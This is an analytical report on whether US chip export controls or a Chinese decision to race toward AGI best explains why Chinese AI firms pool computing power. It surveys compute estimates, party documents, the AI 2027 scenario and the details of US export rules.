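# Do US chip restrictions explain why Chinese firms pool computing power?

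## Pooled computing power in China and two explanations for it

Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised AI chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Compute pooling is any arrangement in which several organisations use the same chips. Chinese AI developers pool compute in several ways. Some share a cluster of machines, some rent capacity from state-run centres or from data centres abroad, and firms occasionally merge.

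Observers disagree about why Chinese firms pool computing power. Some think China's leaders have decided to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, and are gathering the country's chips for the attempt. Others think US export controls have left each Chinese firm with too few chips to compete alone, so firms have to share. A government in a hurry to reach AGI and a group of companies short of chips would both want to concentrate scattered chips in fewer organisations, so that concentration alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

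### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI chip is a processor that does enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions at the same time, which is most of the work in running a modern AI model. Analysts usually measure these chips in "H100-equivalents", after the H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022. The H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second and originally sold for about $44,000, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) rates the Ascend 910C, from the Chinese company Huawei, at about 0.76 of an H100, and Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 at about 2.5 H100s each.

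In a training run, developers repeatedly run data through a model, measure how wrong its output is and adjust its internal settings. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Inference is easy to split up because one person's question can go to machines in one province and the next person's to machines in another. Training is much harder to split across locations because each chip handles part of the data or part of the model, and the chips have to exchange results before the next adjustment, sitting idle while they wait for data.

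The links between chips matter nearly as much as the chips. Blablová and Rahman note that Nvidia's own connection technology moves up to 900 gigabytes a second per chip, compared with 64 for the common standard that Huawei's Ascend 910C used. Huawei has since built its own network, with less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's. A cluster is a large set of chips joined by fast links, usually in one building or on one campus.

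Pooling chips can let one firm finish training a model sooner without delaying another. Suppose two firms have 50,000 chips each, and each plans a training run that would take 100,000 chips three months. Working separately, both would finish in six months. If they combine their chips and take turns, the first finishes after three months and the second still finishes after six. This assumes perfect links between the two sets of chips, which is optimistic. Someone must also decide which firm goes first, which may be one reason rivals don't pool more often. The gain is the same whether a ministry or the companies themselves arrange the deal.

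It is also larger where chips are spread across many developers. In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman judged China's domestically made chips insufficient for frontier models (the most advanced yet built), partly because dozens of developers held them. The training runs Huawei had disclosed on its own chips each used several thousand, while frontier training used hundreds of thousands.

### How much compute China has

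The newest broad estimate, from 27 October 2026, is in *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips through customs and production records. It puts the US share of the AI compute acquired since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. The gap is growing. A Taiwanese news report on the same data, 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, gives the US 78% of the compute acquired in the first half of 2026. It also gives China about 18% of the world's AI chips by count, so part of China's shortfall in compute comes from having weaker chips.

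Other published figures vary widely, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gave Chinese companies just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, but left out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, included both and estimated about an eighth. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives the US roughly 16 times China's computing power. That ratio seems to cover only training compute, because ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* describes it that way, citing a study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The same study puts China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled and rented chips.

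All of these numbers are uncertain. Smuggled chips may make up a third of China's compute, and Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), using data on verified computing clusters, warn that the Chinese figures are lower bounds because the infrastructure is so opaque. The ratio can't be stated much more precisely than between seven and sixteen to one, depending on what you count.

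Cottier and Bye estimate from satellite images of cooling equipment that Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. It is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it holds under 2% of the Institute for Progress total. Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. Cottier and Bye also think Horinger likely serves many different users, so one of China's biggest stocks of AI chips is already pooled, though only in the loosest sense, as any cloud data centre is.

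Chinese firms are short of money as well as chips. The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026) reports that a Chinese research team projected the country's AI-related spending for 2026 at about $220 billion, a quarter of the US level; for capital spending by big technology firms alone, the ratio is one to eight. This complicates the explanation based on export controls, because a firm that can't afford 100,000 chips has the same reason to share computing power as a firm that isn't allowed to buy them.

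### Four forms of pooling

"Pooling" covers four quite different arrangements, and they don't carry equal weight as evidence.

Firms can share a cluster by dividing up time on the same linked machines, while each keeps its own staff, models and secrets. The outward signs are a joint venture, firms renting space in the same data centre, or research papers from rival laboratories that name the same facility.

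Chinese firms can also rent computing power from a state-backed computing centre or a telecom carrier. Outsiders see public tenders, price lists and service contracts, as they would with an ordinary cloud business. China's planned national computing network would extend this arrangement by linking data centres so that users can draw on capacity elsewhere. Renting is not in itself proof of a government programme, since OpenAI and Anthropic also get almost all their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI. It could be informative to know who the provider is and whether it favours some customers over others.

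Chinese firms rent a lot of computing power from foreign companies. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that chips rented abroad made up about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026, and a third of what Chinese developers could use to train the most advanced models. It would be odd for a national crash programme to depend on these chips, since Beijing doesn't control them. Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November after US officials expressed concern, and since 19 November the US remote access rule has required licences for large-scale rentals of this kind.

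Government allocation is a stronger form of pooling, in which officials decide who gets scarce chips. If this were happening, some firms would have chips that others couldn't buy at any price. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that comes close to describing this. About 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, because Beijing had let some in but had not approved large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had each obtained roughly 10,000. Beijing is plainly controlling imports, but similar amounts for several competitors look more like rationing than like gathering chips for one large project. A leadership desperate for AGI would also presumably be tempted to let in the 600,000 chips held in Hong Kong.

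The last form is merger, in which two developers become one company with one stock of chips and one list of research priorities. It is the easiest form to spot, because the companies announce an acquisition and staff change employers, and the hardest to undo.

The important difference between these forms of pooling is who controls training. Firms that share or rent computing power still choose what they train. Under allocation, officials choose which firms can train at all, and after a merger, one management decides for the combined company. Allocation and mergers are therefore closer to what a state would need for a concentrated effort, though companies may also merge simply because they are running out of money.

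### What would count as a decision to build AGI

Because the claim that "China is going for AGI" is too vague to test, this report defines an AGI decision as a commitment by China's top leadership to reach AGI before its rivals, with national resources reassigned to that goal.

Each part of that definition excludes something. The commitment has to come from the top, so enthusiasm from a ministry or a province doesn't qualify. The goal has to be AGI in particular, not AI in general. American officials use a similar notion of AGI. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, repeats an earlier definition of AGI as systems as good as people or better. There also has to be a race, so a hope for some distant decade isn't enough. Finally, resources have to move, which means somebody must lose chips, money or engineers that they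 would otherwise have had.

Leaders may well keep such a commitment secret, but outsiders can check whether resources move, because it is much harder to hide a few hundred thousand chips leaving companies that were making money with them. This is why pooling attracts so much attention.

Several things can be mistaken for a decision to pursue AGI. The most common is state support for AI. Blablová and Rahman describe how the Chinese government has poured investment funds and subsidies into domestic chipmaking for years, but a country can do that for the sake of phones, cars and missiles. Another is China's aim of leading in AI by 2030, which dates from a 2017 national plan. China could meet that aim with excellent factory robots and no AGI.

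Some Chinese companies have AGI goals of their own, but these don't show that the Politburo has decided to pursue AGI. In written testimony for a congressional hearing in April 2026, Kyle Chan observed that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about trying to achieve AGI, while Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole care more about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in the physical world. However, he attributes this emphasis partly to limited access to compute and capital, and leaders who badly wanted AGI but lacked the chips might also talk about efficiency. Scarcity therefore makes it hard to tell whether the leadership has decided to pursue AGI.

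### Why governments care which reading is right

A crash programme is an all-out national effort to get a technology first. The usual model is the wartime Manhattan Project. Governments watch for a rival's crash programme because their own plans depend on how much time they think they have. The American lead in AI looks small. 80,000 Hours puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones, and quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, as saying that "every month counts".

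The size of the lead also affects whether anyone slows down for safety. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* starts from the argument by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead, because otherwise projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Anyone who accepts this argument and also interprets pooling as a decision to pursue AGI will conclude that there is little room to slow down. If that interpretation is wrong, the US gives up caution to outrun a programme that doesn't exist. But a government that mistakes a real crash programme for corporate cost-cutting loses whatever warning it had.

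If US restrictions cause firms to pool computing power, and Washington mistakes the pooling for a crash programme, it is likely to tighten the restrictions, which would give firms more reason to pool. Qian thinks American observers often make this sort of error, mistaking China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities.

Two explanations dominate the debate over why Chinese firms pool computing power, but a third deserves equal standing, and more than one could be true at once. The first is that China's leaders have decided to pursue AGI and are using pooling to gather enough chips for the largest training runs. The second, the survival explanation, is that US restrictions leave each firm too few chips to compete alone. The third, the industrial-policy explanation, is that pooling serves long-standing aims such as self-reliance, regional development and better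 use of idle capacity, and would be happening even if China's leaders had no interest in AGI.

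## The case that pooling reveals a decision to build AGI

China's leaders have never announced a race to AGI, so anyone who thinks they have joined one has to infer it from official documents and from where the country's chips go. Put together from the writers who hold this view, the inference from pooling has four steps:

1. Training the most advanced models rewards concentration. A developer can do more with 100,000 well-connected chips in one place than with the same chips in ten cities.
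2. Rival companies don't willingly give up chips. Each of them is short of compute, and a firm that hands some over is helping a competitor.
3. So if a large share of the country's chips ends up working for one effort, somebody with power over all the companies must have ordered it. In China that means the party leadership.
4. Such an order is expensive, because it takes chips away from businesses that were making money with them. Leaders would pay that price only for a goal of the highest rank, and AGI is the goal that most obviously needs so many chips in one place.

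The argument has some force, partly because Chinese leaders talk openly about concentrating resources. Xi Jinping told entrepreneurs and officials near Beijing in February 2026 that China should make full use of its ability to gather resources for major undertakings, according to New York Times reporting relayed by the Greek outlet Enikos (2026). Chinese leaders also give AI very high priority. In September 2026 the minister of state security called it the main battleground of the rivalry with the US, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026).

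However, the argument applies only to some kinds of pooling. Step 3 requires many chips to work on one effort. Government allocation or a merger could achieve that, but renting capacity or sharing a cluster could not.

Steps 2 and 4 are also open to doubt. A company may give up control of its chips without being ordered to if it has too few to train a competitive model, or too little money to run them. And Beijing has other top priorities. In early 2025 ChinaTalk published a debate between two invented characters, a Believer who thinks China is racing to AGI and a Sceptic who doubts it. The Believer points to a $47 billion round of state investment in chipmaking, and the Sceptic replies that economic or military aims could justify the money just as well.

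The Sceptic accepts most of the inference but argues from the lack of pooling that nobody powerful really believes AGI is close. Chinese buyers added over a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but those chips sat in small, scattered and often underused clusters. The Sceptic's conclusion is also too quick, since leaders might want AGI and still fail to make provinces and companies part with their hardware. Even so, both sides would treat real concentration as important evidence. ChinaTalk, which judged that the Sceptic had the better case, named radical centralisation of resources, together with a change of tone in public statements, as a sign that could change that assessment.

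Officials have since become more ambitious about cluster size. In September 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) set a target of roughly quadrupling China's AI computing capacity by 2030, with single clusters of up to 100,000 chips for the most demanding projects, according to Exame's *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030* (2026). But 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips would equal only about 76,000 H100s, slightly less than the central estimate for Huawei's existing campus at Horinger. Newer chips would raise the figure, but the American site Colossus 2 already has the equivalent of more than a million H100s.

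### Johnson's reading of the party documents

You can't tell from the chips alone what China's leadership wants them for. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), Matthew Johnson tries to establish the leadership's aims from official texts. Johnson is a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, and his article is probably the fullest argument that AGI is a goal of the Chinese state.

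Johnson starts with the 2017 national AI plan from the State Council, China's cabinet, which listed "general artificial intelligence" theory as a research subject. In October 2018 Xi held a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, and urged scientists to venture into unexplored territory. Xi didn't use the term AGI, but Johnson thinks the speech presupposed an ambition to build it.

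After that, much of Johnson's evidence comes from local governments. In 2020 the Beijing city government and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). In May 2023 the city issued measures to promote "general artificial intelligence", promising to pool and manage compute across several cloud providers and to explore new paths to AGI. Anhui province wrote a three-year plan for general AI and co-hosted a competition that drew more than 300 teams. Shanghai issued its own call for AGI research in April 2025, the same month Xi told the Politburo to seize the advantage in AI.

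Johnson thinks national policy then caught up. In June 2025 MIIT officials met to plan the use of large models in manufacturing, and in August the State Council published its "AI+" opinions, which set out how AI should spread through science, industry and government, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. He concludes that AGI has gone from a distant research aim to an explicit policy goal. He argues that the state pursues it through what the party calls the "new national system", in which government builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, while firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into products. He also argues that Beijing need not choose between AGI and practical uses, because the practical uses bring in money and political legitimacy while frontier research keeps the path to AGI open.

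The strongest evidence for this case is local. Beijing city officials publicly put pooled compute and AGI into the same policy. The national evidence is weaker because Johnson relies at important points on what leaders left unsaid. He calls Xi's April 2025 remarks a "tacit endorsement" of AGI and writes that the State Council "effectively designated" applied AGI as a benchmark. But the phrases he quotes from the council's August opinions are about software agents, scientific models and companies built around AI. ChinaTalk's Sceptic, writing before those opinions came out, took the AI+ initiative to mean AI plus almost anything except AGI.

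Even if Johnson is right on every point, having AGI as a policy goal is not the same as deciding to build it. He describes a contest with the US, but he presents AGI as one part of a broad modernisation programme and says that it is not a "quixotic moonshot". He doesn't identify anyone who lost chips or money so that an AGI project could have them.

### What the Chinese term means

Much of this dispute is about translation. The usual Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能. The first two characters mean "general" or "general-purpose", so the phrase can refer to a machine that matches people at nearly everything, or just to a model that can do many different tasks, such as ChatGPT.

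At a meeting in spring 2023, the Politburo stressed the development of 通用人工智能, which ChinaTalk identifies as the first time China's top leaders used the term. The Believer argues that the leaders must at least have talked about human-level machines, because the whole world was discussing ChatGPT and AGI. The Sceptic has a better clue in an opinion article published a couple of months later in *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper. Party media often explain major announcements afterwards. The article referred to the meeting, contrasted the term with specialised AI, and described systems that can handle several tasks, which it said were still at an early stage.

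One of Johnson's own sources, the official summary of the June 2025 meeting, has the same problem. In it, MIIT officials called for coordinated development of "general large models and industry-specific large models". "General" most naturally means "not made for one industry" here, because it is paired with "industry-specific".

The term sometimes has a more ambitious meaning. BIGAI's founders gave it the task of building agents with the core cognitive abilities of a human being. In *People's Daily* in February 2025, Gao Wen, a laboratory head who once briefed Xi on AI, described a transition from "weak" to "strong" AI. Some Chinese writers avoid the ambiguity by using the Latin letters "AGI", as Rong and Hu (2025) did in the headline of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, an article about future war in the Chinese army's newspaper. Readers therefore have to work out the meaning in each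 document, and a count of how often officials use the Chinese phrase is weak evidence of their aims.

English labels can mislead in the same way. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to call AI "super intelligence". That doesn't show that either government has decided to build a superhuman machine.

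### Company ambitions and state priorities

The people who run China's AI companies are much less ambiguous about AGI than its officials. The Believer in the ChinaTalk debate quotes the head of Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, calling AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and a founder of its rival Zhipu planning for AGI with the aim of leading the world. The Sceptic answers that not everyone in the industry is as enthusiastic, citing Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, who considers today's best AI far from AGI. ChinaTalk concludes that the founders dream of AGI, while policymakers put practical gains first. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang in early 2025, supposedly to discuss the government's annual work report. The report's passages on AI concerned wide use of large models and AI-enabled phones and computers.

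State money had also gone to many things. The Bank of China promised one trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years, but the money was for an entire industry that included robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials. MIIT listed "AGI" as a focus of one funding round alongside humanoid robots and the metaverse, and the projects were aimed at data centres with just 1,024 chips.

The debate is from early 2025, and some of the Sceptic's points are now out of date. The Sceptic said Chinese founders couldn't raise serious money, but Zhipu has since arranged a $5 billion financing, according to a 2026 opinion column in the Korean outlet OhmyNews. However, the columnist also describes Chinese companies pushing ahead while the state holds them back, which is hard to reconcile with a government-led sprint. The Sceptic had made a similar point about Baidu, which demonstrated its chatbot in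 March 2023 and then waited months for permission to release it to the public.

Enikos reports that China's leadership still puts near-term applications ahead of AGI, and that the exhibits at the park Xi visited in February included robotic hands threading a needle. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' different direction to both constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy focus.

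Johnson would reply that a government can want both applications and AGI. That's true, but it can't use the same chip for both at once. Running AI in factories, hospitals and schools takes compute, and a country with about a tenth of the world's supply has to divert some of that from training. If leaders had decided to reach AGI first, they would at some point have to order some deployment to stop. The official texts in this debate encourage deployment instead.

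### CSET's study of Wuhan

Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describe AGI as a goal of China's national government. Their paper, *Wuhan's AI Development*, looks for signs of this goal in one city. CSET's earlier study, *China's Cognitive AI Research*, surveyed scientific papers from 2018 to 2022. Most dealt with routine applications, but the study found enough work on forerunners of AGI to judge that China's claims to be pursuing it were genuine.

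In May 2021 the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Huawei and a Wuhan development zone announced a "Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform" to bring AI into the city's industry, science and commerce. In November 2022 a second group, under Peking University, set up an institute in the same zone to build a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society of millions of people built with data on individuals, groups and public services. Officials could use it to predict the effects of policies and to watch for trouble. The researchers expect AI to become more general by interacting with a working city and learning from the results, whereas most Western developers rely on ever more text and images.

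Zhu Songchun, chief scientist of the Peking University group's institute, also directs BIGAI. CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* reports that, in statements to state bodies, he has compared BIGAI's work to "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era programme that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite. He was thus claiming the highest national importance for the work, but he was addressing the state that funds him. ChinaTalk observes that Xi also invokes this style of mobilisation in general terms, but hasn't turned it into a concerted push for AGI.

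Wuhan also pools computing power. Its AI computing centre, next to a supercomputing centre, reportedly served 300 companies by September 2024. Hannas and colleagues see the city as the forerunner of a national effort because Chinese governments often test a national programme in one place first.

They make a good case that well-funded state scientists want AGI, but Wuhan is weak evidence of concentrated chips. Its AI centre had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024, divided among hundreds of customers. That is about what 400 H100s can do, if both ratings use the same number format. The forecast for the whole city in 2025 was 30 exaflops, or roughly 30,000 H100s, well under half of Horinger. Zhu's group also advertises its method as "small data, big tasks", so if Beijing were relying on this route to AGI, it would have less reason to gather the country's chips in one place. Qian says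 American observers commonly mistake examples for the whole landscape, and inferring a national AGI programme from Wuhan may be such a mistake.

### The Centralized Development Zone in AI 2027

The most detailed picture of a Chinese decision to build AGI is fictional. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe, with dates, how AI might develop over the following years. They call much of it guesswork, and it is not evidence of what Beijing has done, but it is useful here because it gives figures for what such a decision would involve.

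In the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, or 3 million H100-equivalents. Its leading developer, a fictional company called DeepCent, is about six months behind the best American one. China's leader has long distrusted software companies and preferred manufacturing, but hawks in the party warn him that he can't ignore the race to AGI any longer. He begins to nationalise AI research. At first the companies share only ideas, but by the end of the year they are sharing trained models and dividing work between their data centres. Meanwhile the government creates a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a huge new data centre for DeepCent.

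By then, almost half of China's AI compute is working for the joint effort, wherever the chips are. The zone receives over 80% of new chips, and more than 90% by the end of the year. By February 2027 it holds 40% of the country's AI compute, about 2 million H100-equivalents, drawing two gigawatts of power. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a footnote that the shares aren't higher because some chips are running social networks or sit in small, distant clusters, and because some companies had already secured large orders and don't want to give everything to the national effort. The companies' reluctance is step 2 of the inference, and in the story it takes the state to overcome it.

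The scenario gives two motives for the decision. US chip controls and a lack of government support have left Chinese developers short of compute, and the hawks have convinced the leader that AGI matters. Because both motives contribute, a reader who saw a real zone like this couldn't rule out export controls as a cause. Kokotajlo and colleagues also assume that scarcity alone isn't enough to make companies pool their compute, since in their story the companies struggle on separately until the leader steps in. The two main explanations disagree about whether real companies would do the same, and a scenario can't settle that.

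The scenario's version of mid-2026 has now passed, and its overall quantities look reasonable next to Epoch AI's 10% and the Institute for Progress's 4.6 million. In *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, one online critic complained that the compute forecast published with the scenario almost ignores Chinese chip production, which would mean it understates what China could assemble. But the concentration the scenario describes hasn't appeared. Horinger has less than 2% of the national total, compared with 40% for the imaginary zone. The scenario also sends four-fifths of new chips to one site, whereas several competing internet companies have been allowed about 10,000 H200 chips each.

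### A hidden programme at Beijing Military City

Someone who believes pooling reveals a decision to build AGI can answer that the real zone is hidden. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, a newsletter piece giving his personal opinion, Joe Webster suggests looking at Beijing Military City. Webster is a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The secure complex, under construction south-west of the capital, covers about 1,500 acres, roughly ten times the size of the Pentagon. Military experts expect it to replace the army's existing command centre in the Western Hills, according to Grey Dynamics' *China’s Military Ambition Seen in World’s Largest Command Center*.

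Webster accepts that the site is probably a command centre but thinks it could also contain a data centre for training AGI models. The site has plenty of room, and a military purpose would explain the guards. There are signs of underground construction, which satellites can't see, and a nearby lake could supply cooling water and partly mask the heat. He also argues that a single campus suits such training better than scattered sites.

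He acknowledges that the case is weak. In a preliminary review that he describes as non-specialist, he found no public evidence of large AI computing facilities there. He adds that a party committed to a secret AGI programme would try to hide the evidence.

Secrecy could explain the lack of evidence, so a critic can't treat that lack as proof that nothing is there. But secrecy can't make the programme more likely than it seemed before anyone looked. Suppose you start out thinking there is a 5% chance that the site hides an AGI data centre, and that concealment would work four times out of five. If a proper search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4%. With perfect concealment, it would stay at 5%. The case therefore has to rest on the other clues, but a wartime headquarters would have the same guards, tunnels and empty land.

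A secret programme would be much easier to hide if it were small. A covert version of the *AI 2027* zone would need over 40% of the chips that the Institute for Progress attributes to China, and companies would notice that they were missing. But estimates of smuggled chips alone differ by more than a million H100-equivalents, so outsiders can't rule out a covert project with 100,000, at Beijing Military City or anywhere else.

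Appealing to secrecy also weakens the argument from pooling. If visible pooling is evidence of a decision to build AGI, its absence must be at least weak evidence against one. Explaining that absence by secrecy makes the claim untestable, because any distribution of chips would then confirm it.

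## How US rules restrict chips, companies and rented computing power

A Chinese developer can get more compute by buying American chips, buying Chinese ones, or renting computing power at home or abroad. Since 2019 the US government has closed or narrowed each of these routes in turn, except renting inside China, which its rules barely restrict. The survival explanation can account for pooling only among firms that the restrictions reach, and only once those firms feel the effects.

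The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. It usually requires sellers to get a licence rather than banning sales outright, and it announces how it will judge applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses nearly all applications, while under "case-by-case review" it considers each one individually. BIS can therefore open or close a market by changing how it judges applications, without changing which chips need a licence.

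### American chips

Until 2022 Washington mostly restricted chip sales to particular Chinese companies. On 7 October 2022 BIS began requiring licences for sales of the most powerful AI chips to anyone in China. The rule covered only chips that were very fast and also exchanged data with other chips very quickly. Nvidia responded by legally selling China the A800 and H800, which had slower links but kept almost all their processing power. BIS closed this loophole a year later by dropping the link-speed test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023.

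BIS measures a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, so TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers to make the results comparable. The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800. According to the rule text reprinted by GOMSA (2026), a customs broker, a chip reaches it with 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip scores differently at different lengths, the highest score counts. The H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the threshold.

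The 2023 rule also applies to Chinese companies abroad. A seller needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, so a Shanghai firm can't avoid the controls by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS reaffirmed this in 2026 guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). "D:5" refers to a group of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

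For chips below 4,800 TPP, BIS applies lower limits that depend on performance per square millimetre. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which it would have been restricted. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it still needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. In July Nvidia said that officials had promised to grant licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

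A bigger reversal came on 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, and AMD its comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20. In January 2026 BIS put the policy into effect with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP. The MI325X, at 20,919, qualifies for this review, but Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, does not.

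Under the licences, a company can ship to China at most half as much of a product as it ships to customers in the US, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the country (BIS, 2026). The seller must also give BIS a list of the Chinese customers who will use the chips remotely, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

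US policy now allows China a limited supply of chips one generation behind the best, but still bars the B200 and its successors. How many chips arrive also depends on China's own import limits, so US rules are not the only cause of the shortage in 2026. Firms that can't easily replace their Nvidia chips have a reason to keep them busy, including by renting out spare hours, and firms without Nvidia chips have a reason to pay for those hours.

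### Chinese chips

A Chinese firm that can't buy from Nvidia can design its own chips or buy Huawei's, but somebody still has to manufacture them. China's most advanced chip manufacturer is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), which relies on foreign machinery. The October 2022 rule restricted sales of that machinery to China, along with spare parts, maintenance and expert advice. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes the aim as forcing Chinese manufacturers back to a technology older than the 14-nanometre generation. (Smaller numbers mean more advanced chips.)

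The restrictions didn't work as planned. In August 2023 Huawei launched a phone with a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC, which CSIS attributes partly to gaps in earlier restrictions on SMIC. BIS had promised to refuse exports of equipment "uniquely required" for chips of 10 nanometres and below, but factories use almost all the same machines for older chips, so sellers could truthfully say their products weren't uniquely required. Chinese manufacturers still depended on foreign equipment, however. Industry experts told CSIS that China's toolmakers could supply less than a tenth of the types of equipment a 7-nanometre factory needs. The US had also persuaded the Dutch government to block sales of the most advanced chip-printing machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

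BIS tightened the equipment controls in October 2023 and again in December 2024. The December 2024 rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), also added high-bandwidth memory to the controls. This is the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor and supplies it with data. A factory that can produce good processors still needs enough of this memory to turn them into competitive AI chips.

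A firm could also design a chip in China and have a foreign foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies, produce it. In January 2025 BIS made this harder with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A foundry must now presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip unless the designer has official approval or the foundry can show otherwise. In November 2026 BIS removed two of the ways a foundry could show this for designers headquartered in China and certain other countries, as a National Law Review (2026) summary explains. Those designers generally need to be on BIS's approved or authorised lists.

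Even Huawei's finished chips carry some legal risk. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" US rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, and advised companies to check first that the supplier had every licence it needed. A state-run computing centre in Inner Mongolia has much less to fear from the US government than a foreign cloud company with American customers does, and this difference favours pooling Ascend chips inside China.

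### The Entity List

Sellers need a licence to supply controlled US items to organisations on BIS's Entity List. A committee of officials from Commerce and other departments can add an organisation by majority vote, but can remove one only by unanimous vote. When the committee adds an organisation, BIS publishes its name, the reason for listing it and the standard BIS will use to judge licence applications.

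The reach of a listing depends on which items count as American. BIS listed Huawei in May 2019, initially over its sales to Iran, but CSIS reports that American companies kept supplying it with many chips they made outside the US. Huawei also designed substitutes and had foreign foundries make them. In May and August 2020 BIS extended the restrictions to foreign-made chips that depended on US technology. Huawei's revenue fell 28.5% in 2021, and in early 2023 it hoped to sell 30 million phones that year, compared with 240 million in 2019.

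The Commerce Department can also license sales to listed companies. CSIS cites a Reuters analysis that found the department approved 113 licences worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers and 188 worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's between November 2020 and April 2021. These figures cover approved sales, and actual shipments may have been smaller. After August 2021, officials refused nearly all licence applications for SMIC's most advanced factories, according to industry sources.

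Six other listed firms are relevant because they build AI models or supply the machines that run them. The dates and reasons below come from BIS's notices in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

| Firm | Main business | Listing took effect | Reason, in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugon | Supercomputers and servers | 24 June 2019 | Military use of its computers |
| Hygon | Processors | 24 June 2019 | Ties to Sugon |
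| iFlytek | Speech recognition and AI models | 9 October 2019 | Repression in Xinjiang |
| SenseTime | Image recognition and AI models | 9 October 2019 | Repression in Xinjiang |
| Inspur Group | Servers | 2 March 2023 | Acquiring US items for the Chinese military |
| Zhipu | AI models | 16 January 2025 | AI research that helps modernise the military |

BIS listed only Zhipu in response to work on large AI models. It listed iFlytek and SenseTime three years before ChatGPT appeared, for reasons unrelated to AGI.

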